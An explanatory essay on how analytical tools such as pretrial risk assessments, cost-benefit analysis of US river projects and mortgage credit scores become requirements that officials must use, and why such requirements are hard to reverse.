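# How AI analysis becomes a legitimacy requirement and why that is hard to reverse

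## What it means for an analysis to be required

Courts, companies and government agencies make many decisions with the help of a formal analysis, such as an estimate of costs and benefits, a credit score, a prediction of whether a defendant will return to court or, more recently, a recommendation from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. These analyses usually start as aids that officials may use or ignore. Some later become legitimacy requirements, meaning that courts, superiors, funders or the public won't accept a decision as proper without them, whether or not a law requires them. The burden of justification then shifts from people who use the analysis to people who decline to use it.

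American criminal courts provided an example of each position, about half a year apart. In July 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided *State v. Loomis* (opinion reproduced by FindLaw). Loomis objected that his sentencing judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment instrument (a checklist or statistical model that scores how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court). The court let judges keep considering the score, but required any judge who does so to explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

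New Jersey courts have the opposite duty. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Section 2A:162-23* (2021), a court that goes against a risk assessment's recommendation on release "shall provide an explanation". In January 2017 a judge in Passaic County had to decide whether to release a nineteen-year-old arrested on weapons charges. The state's pretrial tool, the Public Safety Assessment, scored the defendant at two on the risk of missing court and at four on the risk of a new offence, and flagged a heightened risk for violence. These results produced a recommendation against release. The judge released her on conditions anyway and entered "N/A" where the order called for reasons for departing from the recommendation. Prosecutors appealed. The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division upheld the release in *State of New Jersey v. Iyahna Baker* (2017) because the hearing transcript showed,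 in its view, that the judge had exercised her discretion. The Supreme Court of New Jersey then sent the case back for a written explanation in *State v. Baker* (2017).

An analysis can be compulsory to produce and burdensome to depart from while the decision formally remains free. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Section 2A:162-25* (2022), pretrial staff must run the assessment on eligible defendants, and the judge must explain any departure from it. She does not have to follow it, and in *State v. C.W.* the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (2017) rejected the argument that a recommendation to detain creates a presumption that the defendant has to overcome.

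### Four stages and five sources

Between the Wisconsin position and the New Jersey one lie intermediate degrees of pressure. Four stages cover the range.

| Stage | What an official who leaves the analysis out can expect | Who has to give reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Nothing | People who use it |
| Expected | Questions from colleagues or superiors | Unsettled |
| Required in practice | A cost, such as liability, lost funding or a decision sent back | People who decline it |
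| Required in writing | A breach of a statute, regulation, order, contract or policy | People who decline it |

A tool need not pass through these stages in order. New Jersey's legislators put the duty to run the assessment and the duty to explain departures into the same 2014 act, so the state's judges reached the last stage without a long period in which the assessment was merely expected. The written stage is also not always the most binding. A judge can satisfy a written duty with a line of boilerplate, but a firm whose insurer quietly refuses cover without a certain analysis can't meet that requirement with a formality or avoid it.

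Five sources push a tool towards the later stages. A statute or an executive order can require its use. A buyer or funder can make it a condition of payment. Fear of liability also pushes managers and doctors to use it, because they expect a court to ask why they did without it if things go badly. In judicial review, the judge awards no damages but examines how an authority reached its decision, and may send the decision back because it lacked an analysis or reasons, as happened in *Baker*. Professional custom is the least visible source, because people absorb it in training as part of competent work.

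The source of a requirement affects how it might end. A legislature can repeal a statute and a funder can rewrite its conditions, but no single body can repeal a custom. After the written rule is gone, a judge or opposing lawyer may still consider it careless for an agency to omit the analysis.

There are also good, ordinary reasons to require an analysis. According to a New Jersey Courts committee report, the state's old bail system, as of 2013, put a person's ability to pay cash ahead of the risk to the community. A compulsory assessment at least gives the judge information about risk in every eligible case, using the same method for rich and poor defendants. Written reasons let other people catch bad decisions. One of the concurring justices in *Loomis* wanted sentencing judges to discuss a tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record, so that appeal courts could review the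 explanation and the defendant and the public could follow it.

If a tool is flawed, using it consistently repeats the flaw in every case. The Wisconsin court listed several cautions about COMPAS: the scores rest on group data and cannot identify a specific high-risk individual, some studies had raised questions about how the tool classifies minority offenders, and nobody had yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population. These are reasons to keep testing a required tool, but they do not by themselves show that judges do better without one.

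### Why organisations adopt such tools

Two well-known sociology articles explain why organisations might adopt AI tools that do not work, or adopt them before anyone knows whether they work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations take on procedures which their society regards as rational because doing so brings legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival, whatever the procedures achieve. They call such procedures "myths", meaning that people take them for granted regardless of any evaluation of their results, not that they are useless.

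Meyer and Rowan give an example close to AI analysis, in which an organisation hires economists and commissions econometric studies. Although "no one may read, understand, or believe them", the studies reassure investors and customers, and when a plan fails, managers can use them to show their superiors that they reached it by rational means. An organisation that leaves out the accepted elements is easier to accuse of negligence. Meyer and Rowan trace the pressure to include them to the law, public opinion, important constituents, the education system and the courts' definitions of negligence and prudence, among other sources. They expect organisations to respond by separating their formal procedures from the work people actually do.

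The article states propositions and illustrates them but does not test the theory against data. Its argument applies to good tools as well as bad ones. A hospital may gain legitimacy from an excellent diagnostic system or a poor one, so showing that a tool brings legitimacy does not show that it fails.

DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, describe three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from the state and other bodies an organisation depends on. Normative pressure comes from the professions. Mimetic pressure leads an organisation that is unsure what works to copy others that seem to be doing well. The five sources leave out copying, which can make a tool expected before anyone has threatened a penalty for doing without it. Copying also makes wide use weaker evidence that a tool works,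 because forty-one agencies may be relying on a test that only one of them ran. The historian Theodore Porter puts more weight on distrust of officials, a motive that is clearest in the history of American river projects.

### Why an official follows the tool

An organisation adopts a tool once, but its officials decide case by case whether to follow it. A small model illustrates how blame can sway that choice, but it does not measure how anyone behaves.

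An official has two options, and the tool recommends one of them. She believes that the tool is wrong with probability p. If she follows it and it was wrong, she bears blame F. If she makes an override, a decision that departs from the recommendation, and the tool was right, she bears blame O. A correct decision brings no blame. Following therefore carries expected blame of pF and overriding carries (1 − p)O, so an official who wants only to keep blame low overrides if

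p > O / (O + F).

If the blame is equal, the threshold is 50%, and the official does whatever she thinks is more likely to be right. If O is nine times F, the threshold is 90%, so an official who is 60% sure that the tool is wrong will still follow it. If her confidence is accurate, she will make sixty mistakes in a hundred such cases, whereas overriding the tool would have led to forty.

The duties in the two court cases fit the same model if it also counts the effort of writing an explanation, which is needed even when the decision turns out well. Suppose O and F are both 10 and the effort is 2. A duty to explain overrides, as in New Jersey, raises the threshold from 50% to 60%. A duty to explain reliance on the tool, as in Wisconsin, lowers it from 50% to 40%. Both duties still allow either choice, but they can change the decision in close cases.

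*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a fuller model with a threshold of the same form. A judge can jail a defendant, the safe action, or release him, the risky one. Jailing him needlessly carries a loss of c₁, and a release that goes badly carries a loss of c₂. If that release went against the algorithm's advice, the judge also bears a personal loss of D. Without D, the judge releases when the probability of a bad outcome is no higher than c₁/(c₁ + c₂). After a recommendation to jail, the limit falls to c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + D). With c₁ and c₂ at 1 and D at 8, it falls from 50% to 10%, which matches the simpler model's 90% threshold because a 10% chance of a bad outcome is a 90% chance of a good one.

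In McLaughlin and Spiess's account, the judge's private information gets lost, such as what she learned from the way a defendant answered questions in court. She may know better than the algorithm in a given case and still follow its recommendation. They suggest that designers issue the hard-to-override recommendation less often, or have the algorithm make no recommendation where it is least certain. This withholds some information from the judge but frees her to use her own. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that judges find it harder to decide against a recommendation, and work out what follows. The record of risk scores since 2011 offers evidence on how far real judges behave this way.

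A high threshold is not always a fault, either, because the p in the model is only the official's belief, and officials can be overconfident. If the tool is wrong in only thirty of the hundred cases where they feel 60% sure it is wrong, a heavy penalty on overrides prevents more mistakes than it causes. So how much blame an override should attract depends on whether officials can tell when the tool is wrong.

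### Why a whole field stays with a tool

Blame acts on officials one at a time, but a whole field can also have difficulty leaving a tool. The standard explanation is increasing returns, an idea the economist W. Brian Arthur worked out for competing technologies. A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it, either because engineers improve it with experience or because users benefit from doing what others do. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where drivers may choose either side of the road. Their choices are haphazard at first, but once one side gets far enough ahead by luck, everyone adopts it, and small inducements to individual drivers will not get them to switch back.

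*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two technologies, A and B. Adopters arrive in random order, and half prefer A while half prefer B. In an example with invented numbers, people who prefer B would get 10 from it and 6 from A if nobody had adopted either, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. Once A leads by more than 40 adopters, these people choose A too, and B never recovers. At a lead of 100, A is worth 6 more to them than B, so a subsidy of 1 for B changes nothing. The random order of arrival determines which technology wins. The paper concludes that an economy can end up on a path that is not necessarily efficient and that ordinary taxes or subsidies do not easily change.

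For institutions, lock-in means that leaving a tool is harder than keeping it because other rules, contracts and skills depend on it. Arthur's model is a good but incomplete analogy, because its adopters choose one by one and no authority can move them all together. A government can sometimes do this by abolishing a tool for every office on the same date. Arthur himself remarked, of his island where drivers settle on one side of the road, that policy would have to find means other than marginal inducements. Lock-in also doesn't prove that a tool is inferior, since the island's drivers may have settled on the better side.

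### Ending a requirement and challenging a decision

Reversibility is an institution's ability to stop using or requiring a tool without unacceptable expense or disruption. Contestability is an affected person's ability to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. Either can exist without the other, though they are easy to confuse because both sound like remedies for a bad tool.

Poland's scheme for profiling the unemployed had the first and very little of the second. From 2014 to 2019, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), job-centre staff interviewed people at a computer, and the program gave each item of data between 0 and 8 points. The total put each person in one of three profiles, which limited the help they could apply for. About a third of the unemployed fell into the third profile, according to figures from the Berlin research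 institute HIIG, and could seek only a very narrow range of assistance. Applicants did not know how the program calculated their scores or which answers the clerk had picked for them. Some complained formally, but the rules made it difficult to change category. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, recommended a right to appeal, which implies that people lacked one.

The staff were a weak safeguard. In an official evaluation, 44% of them called the tool useless in their everyday work. Even so, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were reluctant to override it, partly for policy and organisational reasons, and that some worked around the program without openly correcting it. The country's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the scheme in the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that the underlying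 law violated the constitution. The government stopped using the system a year later, too late to help people whom the third profile had shut out of assistance in 2015.

In another Polish system, a person can win a dispute while the tool stays in use. Since 2013 clinics have used e-WUŚ, a database check, to verify a patient's health insurance before each visit. Outdated records led to thousands of errors, so the government let patients dispute the result by signing a statement of disagreement. They can then see the doctor and have two weeks to bring evidence such as pay slips. GISWatch reports that this works well in most cases, though less well for migrants without a national ID number and for homeless people without papers.

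In New Jersey, defendants can challenge the recommendation that a pretrial assessment produces, but judges have no power to drop the assessment itself. In 2018, the state's Supreme Court ruled that a charge that automatically generates a recommendation against release, such as carjacking or first-degree robbery, cannot alone justify detention. It allowed some defendants whose detention rested solely on such a recommendation to ask for their hearings to be reopened. Pretrial staff still had to run the assessment on every eligible defendant, and only the legislature could relieve them of that duty.

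## Cost-benefit calculation becomes a condition for river projects, 1920s to 1960s

New Jersey's legislators made pretrial scores compulsory with a single act, but American river engineers took about thirty years to reach a similar point with cost-benefit analysis. This method compares a project's total benefits and costs, in money where possible. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds military works and also plans and builds civilian dams, levees and harbours, had long advised Congress on which river projects to pay for. Early in the twentieth century, people outside the Corps usually accepted its numbers on its authority alone, according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of Theodore Porter's book *Trust in Numbers* (1995). The Corps therefore had little need for a standard method.

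Bigger budgets brought demands for accountability. The Corps first tried to standardise its routine economic procedures in the 1920s, according to *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (National Research Council, 2004). In 1927 Congress ordered the Corps to study all the country's major river basins for navigation, hydropower, irrigation and flood control. The resulting "308 reports", named after the number of the congressional document behind them, contained some estimates of benefits and costs. The studies did not always support building. In 1931 the Corps concluded that further navigation works on the Chehalis River in Washington state were not justified, according to a Cato Institute history of the river's flood disputes.

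### The 1936 test

By 1935 a favourable ratio of benefits to costs was a useful political defence, although no flood-control statute yet required one. That June, Riley Wilson, who chaired the House Flood Control Committee, introduced a $370 million bill for 285 projects in 34 states. He feared that sceptics would call it a "pork barrel", meaning spending designed to please members' own districts. *The Origins and Development of Federal Flood Control Policy* (Jenkins and Gray, 2025) reports that he planned to answer that the Corps had investigated every project and found a favourable ratio.

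House members then undermined this defence by adding their own projects during the debate. They had voted 239 to 112 to take up the bill, but passed the enlarged version by only 153 to 141 later the same day. Senators added another $129 million. Millard Tydings of Maryland objected to passing such a large bill without a report from the army engineers or a committee's examination of each item, and the Senate voted 29 to 20 to send it back to committee.

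Floods in March 1936 killed between 150 and 200 people, reached the National Mall in Washington and revived the flood-control bill in Congress. The U.S. *Flood Control Act of 1936*, which became law on 22 June, declared that the federal government should take part in flood-control works if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded the estimated costs and if people's lives and "social security" would otherwise suffer.

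The words "to whomsoever" allow a project to pass even if a few landowners gain and taxpayers across the country pay. Congress neither explained how to estimate a benefit nor set a penalty for a wrong estimate. It told the Secretaries of War and Agriculture only to "be guided" by the principle in their reports. In the same act it approved works on two small rivers in Mississippi, the Homochitto and the Buffalo, with the note "no report to Congress", although the Corps held data on both. In a passage quoted by the National Research Council, Porter called the act a heroic effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits". However, the floods probably won more votes than the test did. Tydings, whose own state had flooded, stayed silent the second time.

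### How discounting works

A dam costs most of its money at the start and yields benefits over decades. To compare the two, analysts use discounting, which converts future sums into their value today. If $100 earns 2.5% interest, it grows to $102.50 in a year, so $102.50 due next year is worth $100 now. By the same reasoning, $100 due in fifty years is worth about $29 today. At 7% it is worth only about $3.40, because a much smaller sum invested now would grow to $100 in that time. In general, a benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of

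B / (1 + r)^t,

where r is the discount rate.

Suppose a dam costs $10 million at once and then prevents $0.6 million of flood damage a year for fifty years. The benefits add up to $30 million before discounting. Discounting each year's benefit and adding the results gives

$0.6 million × [1 − (1 + r)^−50] / r.

| Discount rate | Value of the benefits today | Ratio of benefits to costs |
|---|---|---|
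| 0% | $30.0 million | 3.0 |
| 2.5% | $17.0 million | 1.7 |
| 3.125% | $15.1 million | 1.5 |
| 7% | $8.3 million | 0.83 |

The dam and the floods are the same in every row. The project's benefits exceed its costs only at discount rates below about 5.6%. The assumed lifetime also matters. At 2.5%, counting a hundred years of benefits instead of fifty raises the benefit-cost ratio from 1.7 to 2.2, but at 7% it adds almost nothing, because benefits so far away are worth very little today.

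Economists have never agreed on the correct discount rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Benefit-Cost Analysis and the Discount Rate for the Corps of Engineers* (2003) describes the main disagreement. The Corps bases its rate on what the government pays for long-term borrowing. Critics want a higher rate, close to the return on private investment, because money spent on a dam could have earned that return elsewhere. Supporters of a low rate reply that public works benefit people for generations, and that a high rate reduces most of those benefits to almost nothing.

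### Rivals attack the Corps's figures

Porter writes that the Corps's economic numbers became "objects of bitter controversy" around 1940. Railroads, which competed with river barges for freight, and private utilities, which competed with federal hydropower, had the money and the motive to question the Corps's estimates. But Porter gives most weight to fights inside the government, especially with the Department of Agriculture and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation works in the West.

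One dispute was over secondary benefits. If irrigation lets a farmer grow more sugar beet, the extra crop is a primary benefit. The Bureau of Reclamation also wanted to count secondary benefits in the surrounding region, such as more business for a local sugar mill. From a national point of view, some of those gains are only transfers, because the local mill may be taking business from a mill in another state. An agency that counted them could justify projects that an agency using the stricter method would have to reject.

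In 1946 the Corps, the Federal Power Commission and the departments of the Interior, Agriculture and Commerce set up a subcommittee to agree on common rules. It spent its first years studying each agency's practices, and found fundamental differences in what they counted and how they measured it. Its conclusions appeared in May 1950 as the Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee's *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects*, soon known as the Green Book.

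The Green Book asked agencies to judge projects from a national viewpoint and seek the largest surplus of benefits over costs instead of the highest ratio. The two measures can favor different projects. A $10 million dam with benefits worth $17 million has a better ratio than a $20 million dam with benefits worth $30 million, but the second leaves a surplus of $10 million and the first only $7 million. The Green Book recommended an interest rate of 2.5% for federal costs and at least 4% for private costs, and limited the period of analysis to 100 years. It also told analysts to describe effects that have no price, such as the loss of a scenic or historic site, and not to play them down.

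The Green Book was not binding. According to Hufschmidt's *Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a history of the method from 1933 to 1985, the parent committee adopted the report only "as a basis for consideration", and no agency ever formally adopted it as a set of strict rules. On 31 December 1952, the Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed water projects for the president before they went to Congress, issued Circular A-47. The circular made many of the Green Book's procedures mandatory, restricted secondary benefits and cut the time horizon to fifty years. According to the Congressional Research Service, throughout the 1950s the bureau would not approve Corps projects with a benefit-cost ratio below 1.0, and the ratio included only effects measured in dollars.

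The test had therefore been in a statute for sixteen years before an office with power over the Corps's proposals began to enforce it strictly. President Kennedy's administration rescinded the circular in 1962 and approved broader objectives, including people's well-being and the preservation of natural resources, but the water agencies still had to calculate benefits and costs. They now did so under uniform standards for the first time, and the new formula raised their discount rate from 2.5% to 3.125%. The National Research Council found in 2004 that cost-benefit analysis was still the key criterion in the Corps's planning studies. By then, cost-benefit analysis had also spread well beyond rivers, notably through a 1981 executive order on federal regulation.

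### Distrust, economists and better decisions

According to Porter, agencies turned to standard calculations because people distrusted their judgement. In *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem of Distrust*, Porter (2007) argues that engineers practised the method before economists joined them, and that its impersonal rules suited agencies under political constraint. He does not think experts welcomed the rules. In an interview with the developer Adam Florin, published as *The Greatest Number*, he described professionals who would have used their expertise flexibly if sceptical outsiders had not criticised them. Accountants and public engineers often lacked the credibility to depart from a rule, so they made their decisions look as automatic as possible.

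The sequence of events largely fits this account. The calculations became stricter as outsiders gained reasons to object, first to growing budgets, then to the 1935 bill, and then to the agencies' incompatible figures. Academic economists also came to the subject late. Hufschmidt notes that the subcommittee hired none as consultants and found very little in economics journals to guide it. The major academic books on the subject began to appear in 1958, eight years after the Green Book.

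Economists inside the government helped shape the method, and a simple contrast between engineers and economists understates their role. Mark Regan, the intellectual leader of the Green Book's small staff, worked at the Bureau of Agricultural Economics. John Maurice Clark, a professor at Columbia University, had already set out most of the method's basic concepts in a 1935 study for a federal planning board, including how to value illness, death and the labour of people who would otherwise be unemployed. Economists did not impose the method on the Corps, but the agencies could draw on economic ideas when they needed a defence.

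A rival explanation is that cost-benefit analysis spread because it led to better decisions. The Chehalis River offers some support. In 1944 the Corps calculated that storing floodwater there would cost 153% of the benefits, even with generous allowances for irrigation and cleaner water. When local governments asked again in 1966, no new dam site the Corps considered had a benefit-cost ratio above 0.4, and nobody built a dam. The Corps existed to build large works, yet it had twice refused one because of its own calculations. Circular A-47 had a similar effect on a larger scale, since the water agencies and their allies in Congress regarded it as a severe restraint.

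These refusals show that the test could stop a project, but not how many poor projects passed it or how many good ones failed. The Cato Institute account also faults the Corps for asking whether a given dam was worth its cost instead of looking for the cheapest way to reduce flooding. Small measures, such as restored wetlands, can fail the test when analysts judge each one separately, even if they would work together.

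The two explanations are compatible, since the Bureau of the Budget's distrust of the Corps could lead it to stop the Corps from wasting money. Porter also sees some merit in impersonal rules. He told Florin that officials who hand out welfare according to their own sense of need may favour people close to them, while fixed rules protect people whom others see as different.

### The dispute moves to the assumptions

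A required number gives a project's supporters and opponents a reason to dispute what goes into it. *Waterway Criteria*, an article in Resources, observed that a benefit-cost ratio of 1:1 or better had "attained the authority of dogma" while the methods behind it remained open to question. The Corps shared some of these doubts, and in 1960 it began to overhaul its estimates of navigation benefits to correct what the article calls "built-in biases".

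The best-documented example of questionable figures is the Tocks Island Dam, which Congress authorised on the Delaware River in 1962. Robert Socolow, who openly hoped the dam would not be built, examined the Corps's case for it in *Failures of Discourse*, an essay from the mid-1970s. The Corps planned for 9.4 million visitor-days of recreation a year at $1.35 each, or about $12.7 million, almost half of the project's annual benefits. Two successive governors of New Jersey said they would approve the project only if the Corps cut the recreation facilities to 40% of the planned size, but the Corps kept its figure. Socolow inferred that the effect on the cost-benefit calculation must have strongly influenced this decision, although he had no document in which an official admitted it.

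The Corps also used two discount rates, 3.125% for its own project and 4.5% for the cheapest alternative source of water, on the grounds that any other builder would have to borrow at a higher rate. It valued the dam's water supply at the cost of that alternative, so the higher rate raised both the alternative's estimated cost and the value it assigned to the dam's water.

Small changes of this kind can decide a close case. At a 7% discount rate, the $10 million dam in the worked example needs about $125,000 more in benefits each year to reach a ratio of 1.0. At the Tocks Island price, 93,000 extra visitor-days a year would provide that amount.

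The suspicion continued after the 1960s. In 2000 a Corps economist alleged that officials had manipulated an analysis to support a large project on the upper Mississippi, and a Defense Department investigation suggested that the Corps might have an institutional bias towards large construction. But critics could attack the visitor forecast at Tocks Island because the Corps had written it down, whereas outsiders had much less to check when people accepted the Corps's figures on authority.

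Control over the assumptions in these analyses also became valuable. In 1966 the White House proposed letting the head of a new Department of Transportation rewrite the standards for the Corps's analyses. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, the proposal became a major problem for the bill to create the department, and sixteen members of Congress raised it with President Johnson. In 1974 Congress wrote the formula for the water agencies' discount rate into law.

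The executive branch later bypassed that formula without repealing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects* (2016) describes two benefit-cost ratios for every project. The Corps planned projects at the legal rate, which was 3.125% that year, but the president's budget office recalculated the ratios at 7% and left most projects that scored below 2.5 out of the budget. The dam in the worked example would have passed the Corps's test with a ratio of 1.5, but its ratio of 0.83 at the 7% rate would have left it little chance of being funded in the president's budget.

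## The credit score becomes a condition for a mortgage, 1974 to 2026

American river engineers had to produce favourable cost-benefit ratios because the president's budget office could turn down a project without one. Mortgage lenders came under similar pressure from the companies that buy their loans. Lenders sell many of their home loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, which Congress chartered to keep money flowing into housing. The two companies hold the loans or bundle them into securities for investors. Lenders who sell to them must follow their rules, which since the 1990s have included a credit score, a number computed from a person's credit records that ranks how likely they are to repay.

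### How a score works and what it replaced

Fair, Isaac & Company, the firm behind the FICO score, began selling scoring systems to finance companies in the late 1950s, according to Martha Poon's *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (2009), a history of how scores entered the mortgage business. The early systems were printed cards. A clerk found the points for each fact about an applicant and added them up.

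The points come from the records of past loans. Suppose a lender has files on 10,000 former borrowers. Of the 1,000 who had recently missed a payment on another debt, 800 repaid and 200 defaulted, so the odds of repayment were 4 to 1. Of the other 9,000, 8,700 repaid and 300 defaulted, or 29 to 1. If the lender wants every 20 points on its scale to double the odds, a clean recent record is worth

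20 × log₂(29 / 4) ≈ 57 points

more than a missed payment. Statisticians do the same for other facts, such as how much the person already owes, and adjust the points where two facts overlap.

The FICO score that mortgage lenders use draws only on the files of credit bureaus, the companies that collect repayment records. Fair Isaac placed a formula at each of the three big American bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, and sold the resulting scores, which range from 300 to 850, under one brand. The formulas leave out income and occupation because keeping that data current would be too expensive for the bureaus.

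Before 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac tried to control the quality of loans with thick books of guidelines. Lenders graded loans from A to D, but they read the rules differently, so one lender's A-minus could look like another's B. Brokers could also manipulate credit reports, which combined the files of several bureaus, to get a loan through. Former Fair Isaac staff told Poon that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept adding rules to close such loopholes, until a lender who followed them exactly would not have made any loans. A bureau score gave the two companies a measure that brokers could not edit.

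### What Regulation B allows

Federal law had already given statistical scoring one privilege concerning age. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first banned discrimination by sex and marital status, and Congress added age and other grounds in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the act, makes an exception on age for any scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". BankersOnline's *When You Use Credit Scores* explains that such a system must be built with sound statistical techniques from the lender's own data, or validated on that data. Under the rule, any other method counts as "judgmental", even if a computer carries it out.

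A qualifying system may use age as a predictor. It can give a 25-year-old fewer points because borrowers of that age have defaulted more often, but it may not count age against anyone aged 62 or over. A loan officer who has noticed the same pattern may not mark the 25-year-old down for it, and may consider age only where it bears on a specific element of creditworthiness. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary (CFPB) gives the example of estimating when a reverse mortgage, a loan to an older homeowner, will fall due. Any lender may count age in favour of an applicant aged 62 or over.

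The commentary allows lenders to combine a qualifying score with an officer's judgement and to keep a separate scorecard for young applicants with short records, according to BankersOnline's *Reg B*. The rule does not require lenders to score anyone. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* notes that lenders may also use scoring systems that fail the statistical test if they follow the rules for judgmental systems.

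Bhide (2017) argues that American rules strongly encouraged lenders to rely on FICO scores, and that this spurred the trade in loan-backed securities. The age exception can explain little of this directly, because FICO's bureau scores leave age out and so never needed the exception. But the exception did make the legality of using an applicant's age depend on statistical proof, so a lender with data could use age in ways that an experienced loan officer could not.

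### The letters of 1995

In the early 1990s Freddie Mac's researchers compared how mortgages had performed with what lenders had known at the start, and found that credit bureau scores predicted performance well. On 11 July 1995 the company wrote to the industry, asking lenders to add the scores to their usual review of an applicant's credit history and to examine people with poor scores most rigorously, according to American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*.

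Poon reports that Freddie Mac set a credit score of 660 as the approximate boundary for a "prime" loan. Its research had found that borrowers below 620 were 18 times more likely to enter foreclosure than borrowers above 660. The company did not intend 660 as a firm cut-off, since other strengths in an application could make up for a low score.

Fannie Mae followed in October with eight single-spaced pages of guidance. Industry insiders told Poon that it had little choice, because lenders were selling it loans that Freddie Mac had already rejected. Freddie Mac's use of scores had made it expensive for Fannie Mae to do without them. Fannie Mae's letter said that the loans it received should be no riskier than those sold to Freddie Mac.

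The letter did not yet require lenders to use scores. Fannie Mae promised not to make lenders buy back existing loans that failed the new method, and during a transition period it would not challenge a lender on the basis of scores alone. However, lenders would soon have to send a name and Social Security number with every loan file, so that Fannie Mae could look up the scores and consider them even if the lender had not.

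*Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring*, in the trade paper American Banker, called the use of scores inevitable and concluded that lenders "don't have any genuine alternatives", since Freddie Mac was already using them in its quality checks. It predicted that Fannie Mae would encourage scoring and "perhaps eventually" require it. In terms of the four stages, scoring was moving from expected to required in practice within months, before lenders had any general written duty to use it.

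### One company's score spreads

Freddie Mac chose to use the finished FICO score, rather than the bureaus' raw records, in Loan Prospector, an automated underwriting program that recommends whether the company should accept a loan. The program also weighs the property, the size of the loan and other facts. Poon sees the choice to use the finished score as decisive because a FICO score of 660 could mean the same thing in all underwriting programs, even if they valued a house or an income differently.

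Standard & Poor's, one of the agencies whose bond ratings Congress later tried to remove from federal rules, spread the use of credit scores beyond Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It rated securities backed by other lenders' mortgages and offered to test those lenders' underwriting software. It used FICO scores in the tests, which gave software companies a strong reason to include the scores in their products. In 1998, about half of prime mortgages and 30% of non-prime mortgages had a score in their underwriting data, and by 2003 virtually all did.

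At Fannie Mae, the requirement later outlasted the score's use in the decision. When the secrecy of FICO's formula became a political issue around 2000, Fannie Mae took the score out of the risk assessment in Desktop Underwriter, its automated program, and used raw credit data instead. Lenders still had to submit a FICO score with each application. Poon infers that investors needed it to compare Fannie Mae's securities with other companies'. Unlike the unread studies in Meyer and Rowan's example, these scores gave investors information they used.

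A common scale also changed how lenders treated risky applicants. Under the older rules, lenders mostly approved or refused them. With scores, they could offer almost anyone a loan and charge more for lower scores, and some created hundreds of price levels. Poon argues that this made it possible to turn subprime loans, those to people with weak credit, into a mass product for investors. She objects to explanations of the 2007 crisis that rest on greed or irrational enthusiasm alone. Her evidence, from trade documents and interviews, shows clearly how the score spread, but it can't show how much of the lending boom the score caused.

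### What one score band costs

Fannie Mae charges lenders an upfront fee based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Lenders usually recover the fee from the borrower, either at closing or through a higher interest rate. The table applies the rates in Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) to a $300,000 loan with a term of more than 15 years, used to buy a $375,000 home.

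| Score | Fee rate | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| 780 or more | 0.375% | $1,125 |
| 760–779 | 0.625% | $1,875 |
| 740–759 | 0.875% | $2,625 |
| 720–739 | 1.250% | $3,750 |
| 700–719 | 1.375% | $4,125 |
| 680–699 | 1.750% | $5,250 |
| 660–679 | 1.875% | $5,625 |
| 640–659 | 2.250% | $6,750 |
| 639 or less, or no score | 2.750% | $8,250 |

Dropping one band costs this borrower between $375 and $1,500. Someone who scores 699 instead of 700 pays $1,125 more, although the two scores indicate almost the same risk. The score matters much less to people with large deposits. If the same $300,000 loan covered only half the value of the home, the fee would be at most $375. Fannie Mae also waives these fees for some buyers, including first-time buyers whose income is no higher than the local median.

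In late 2025, Fannie Mae removed its minimum score of 620 for loans that lenders submit to Desktop Underwriter, according to an entry of 17 November in the matrix's change log. For loans that a person underwrites by hand, lenders must still use the older FICO model, now called Classic FICO, and meet a minimum score, according to Fannie Mae's *Lender Letter LL-2026-06* (2026). Applicants therefore face a stricter rule about scores when a person underwrites their loan than when the software does.

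### Access and discrimination

Freddie Mac presented scoring as fairer than the judgement it supplemented. Ann Schnare, a senior vice president, told American Banker that Loan Prospector predicted repayment equally well for black, Hispanic and white borrowers and at every level of income. She also expected cheaper processing to bring in new buyers, and said a $400 saving would increase the number of African Americans who qualified for a mortgage by 8%. Freddie Mac had promoted the scores and built the software, so outsiders had good reason to want independent tests of both claims. Fair Isaac said its bureau models contained no information about race, income or marital status.

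Critics feared that credit scoring would lead lenders to turn down more minority applicants, even if no one intended it. In 1995 American Banker found no hard evidence on the question. BankersOnline reported that consumer advocates also alleged that scoring might perpetuate earlier discrimination and be too rigid for people on low incomes.

Schnare and the critics could both have been right, because a score can be equally accurate for two groups and still exclude more people from one. Suppose that 20% of group A and 40% of group B score below a lender's cut-off, and that people with the same score default equally often in both groups. The lender refuses twice as large a share of group B, even though it treats people with the same score the same way. If past exclusion from good jobs or cheap credit explains group B's lower scores, an accurate score will carry the effects of that exclusion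 into new lending decisions.

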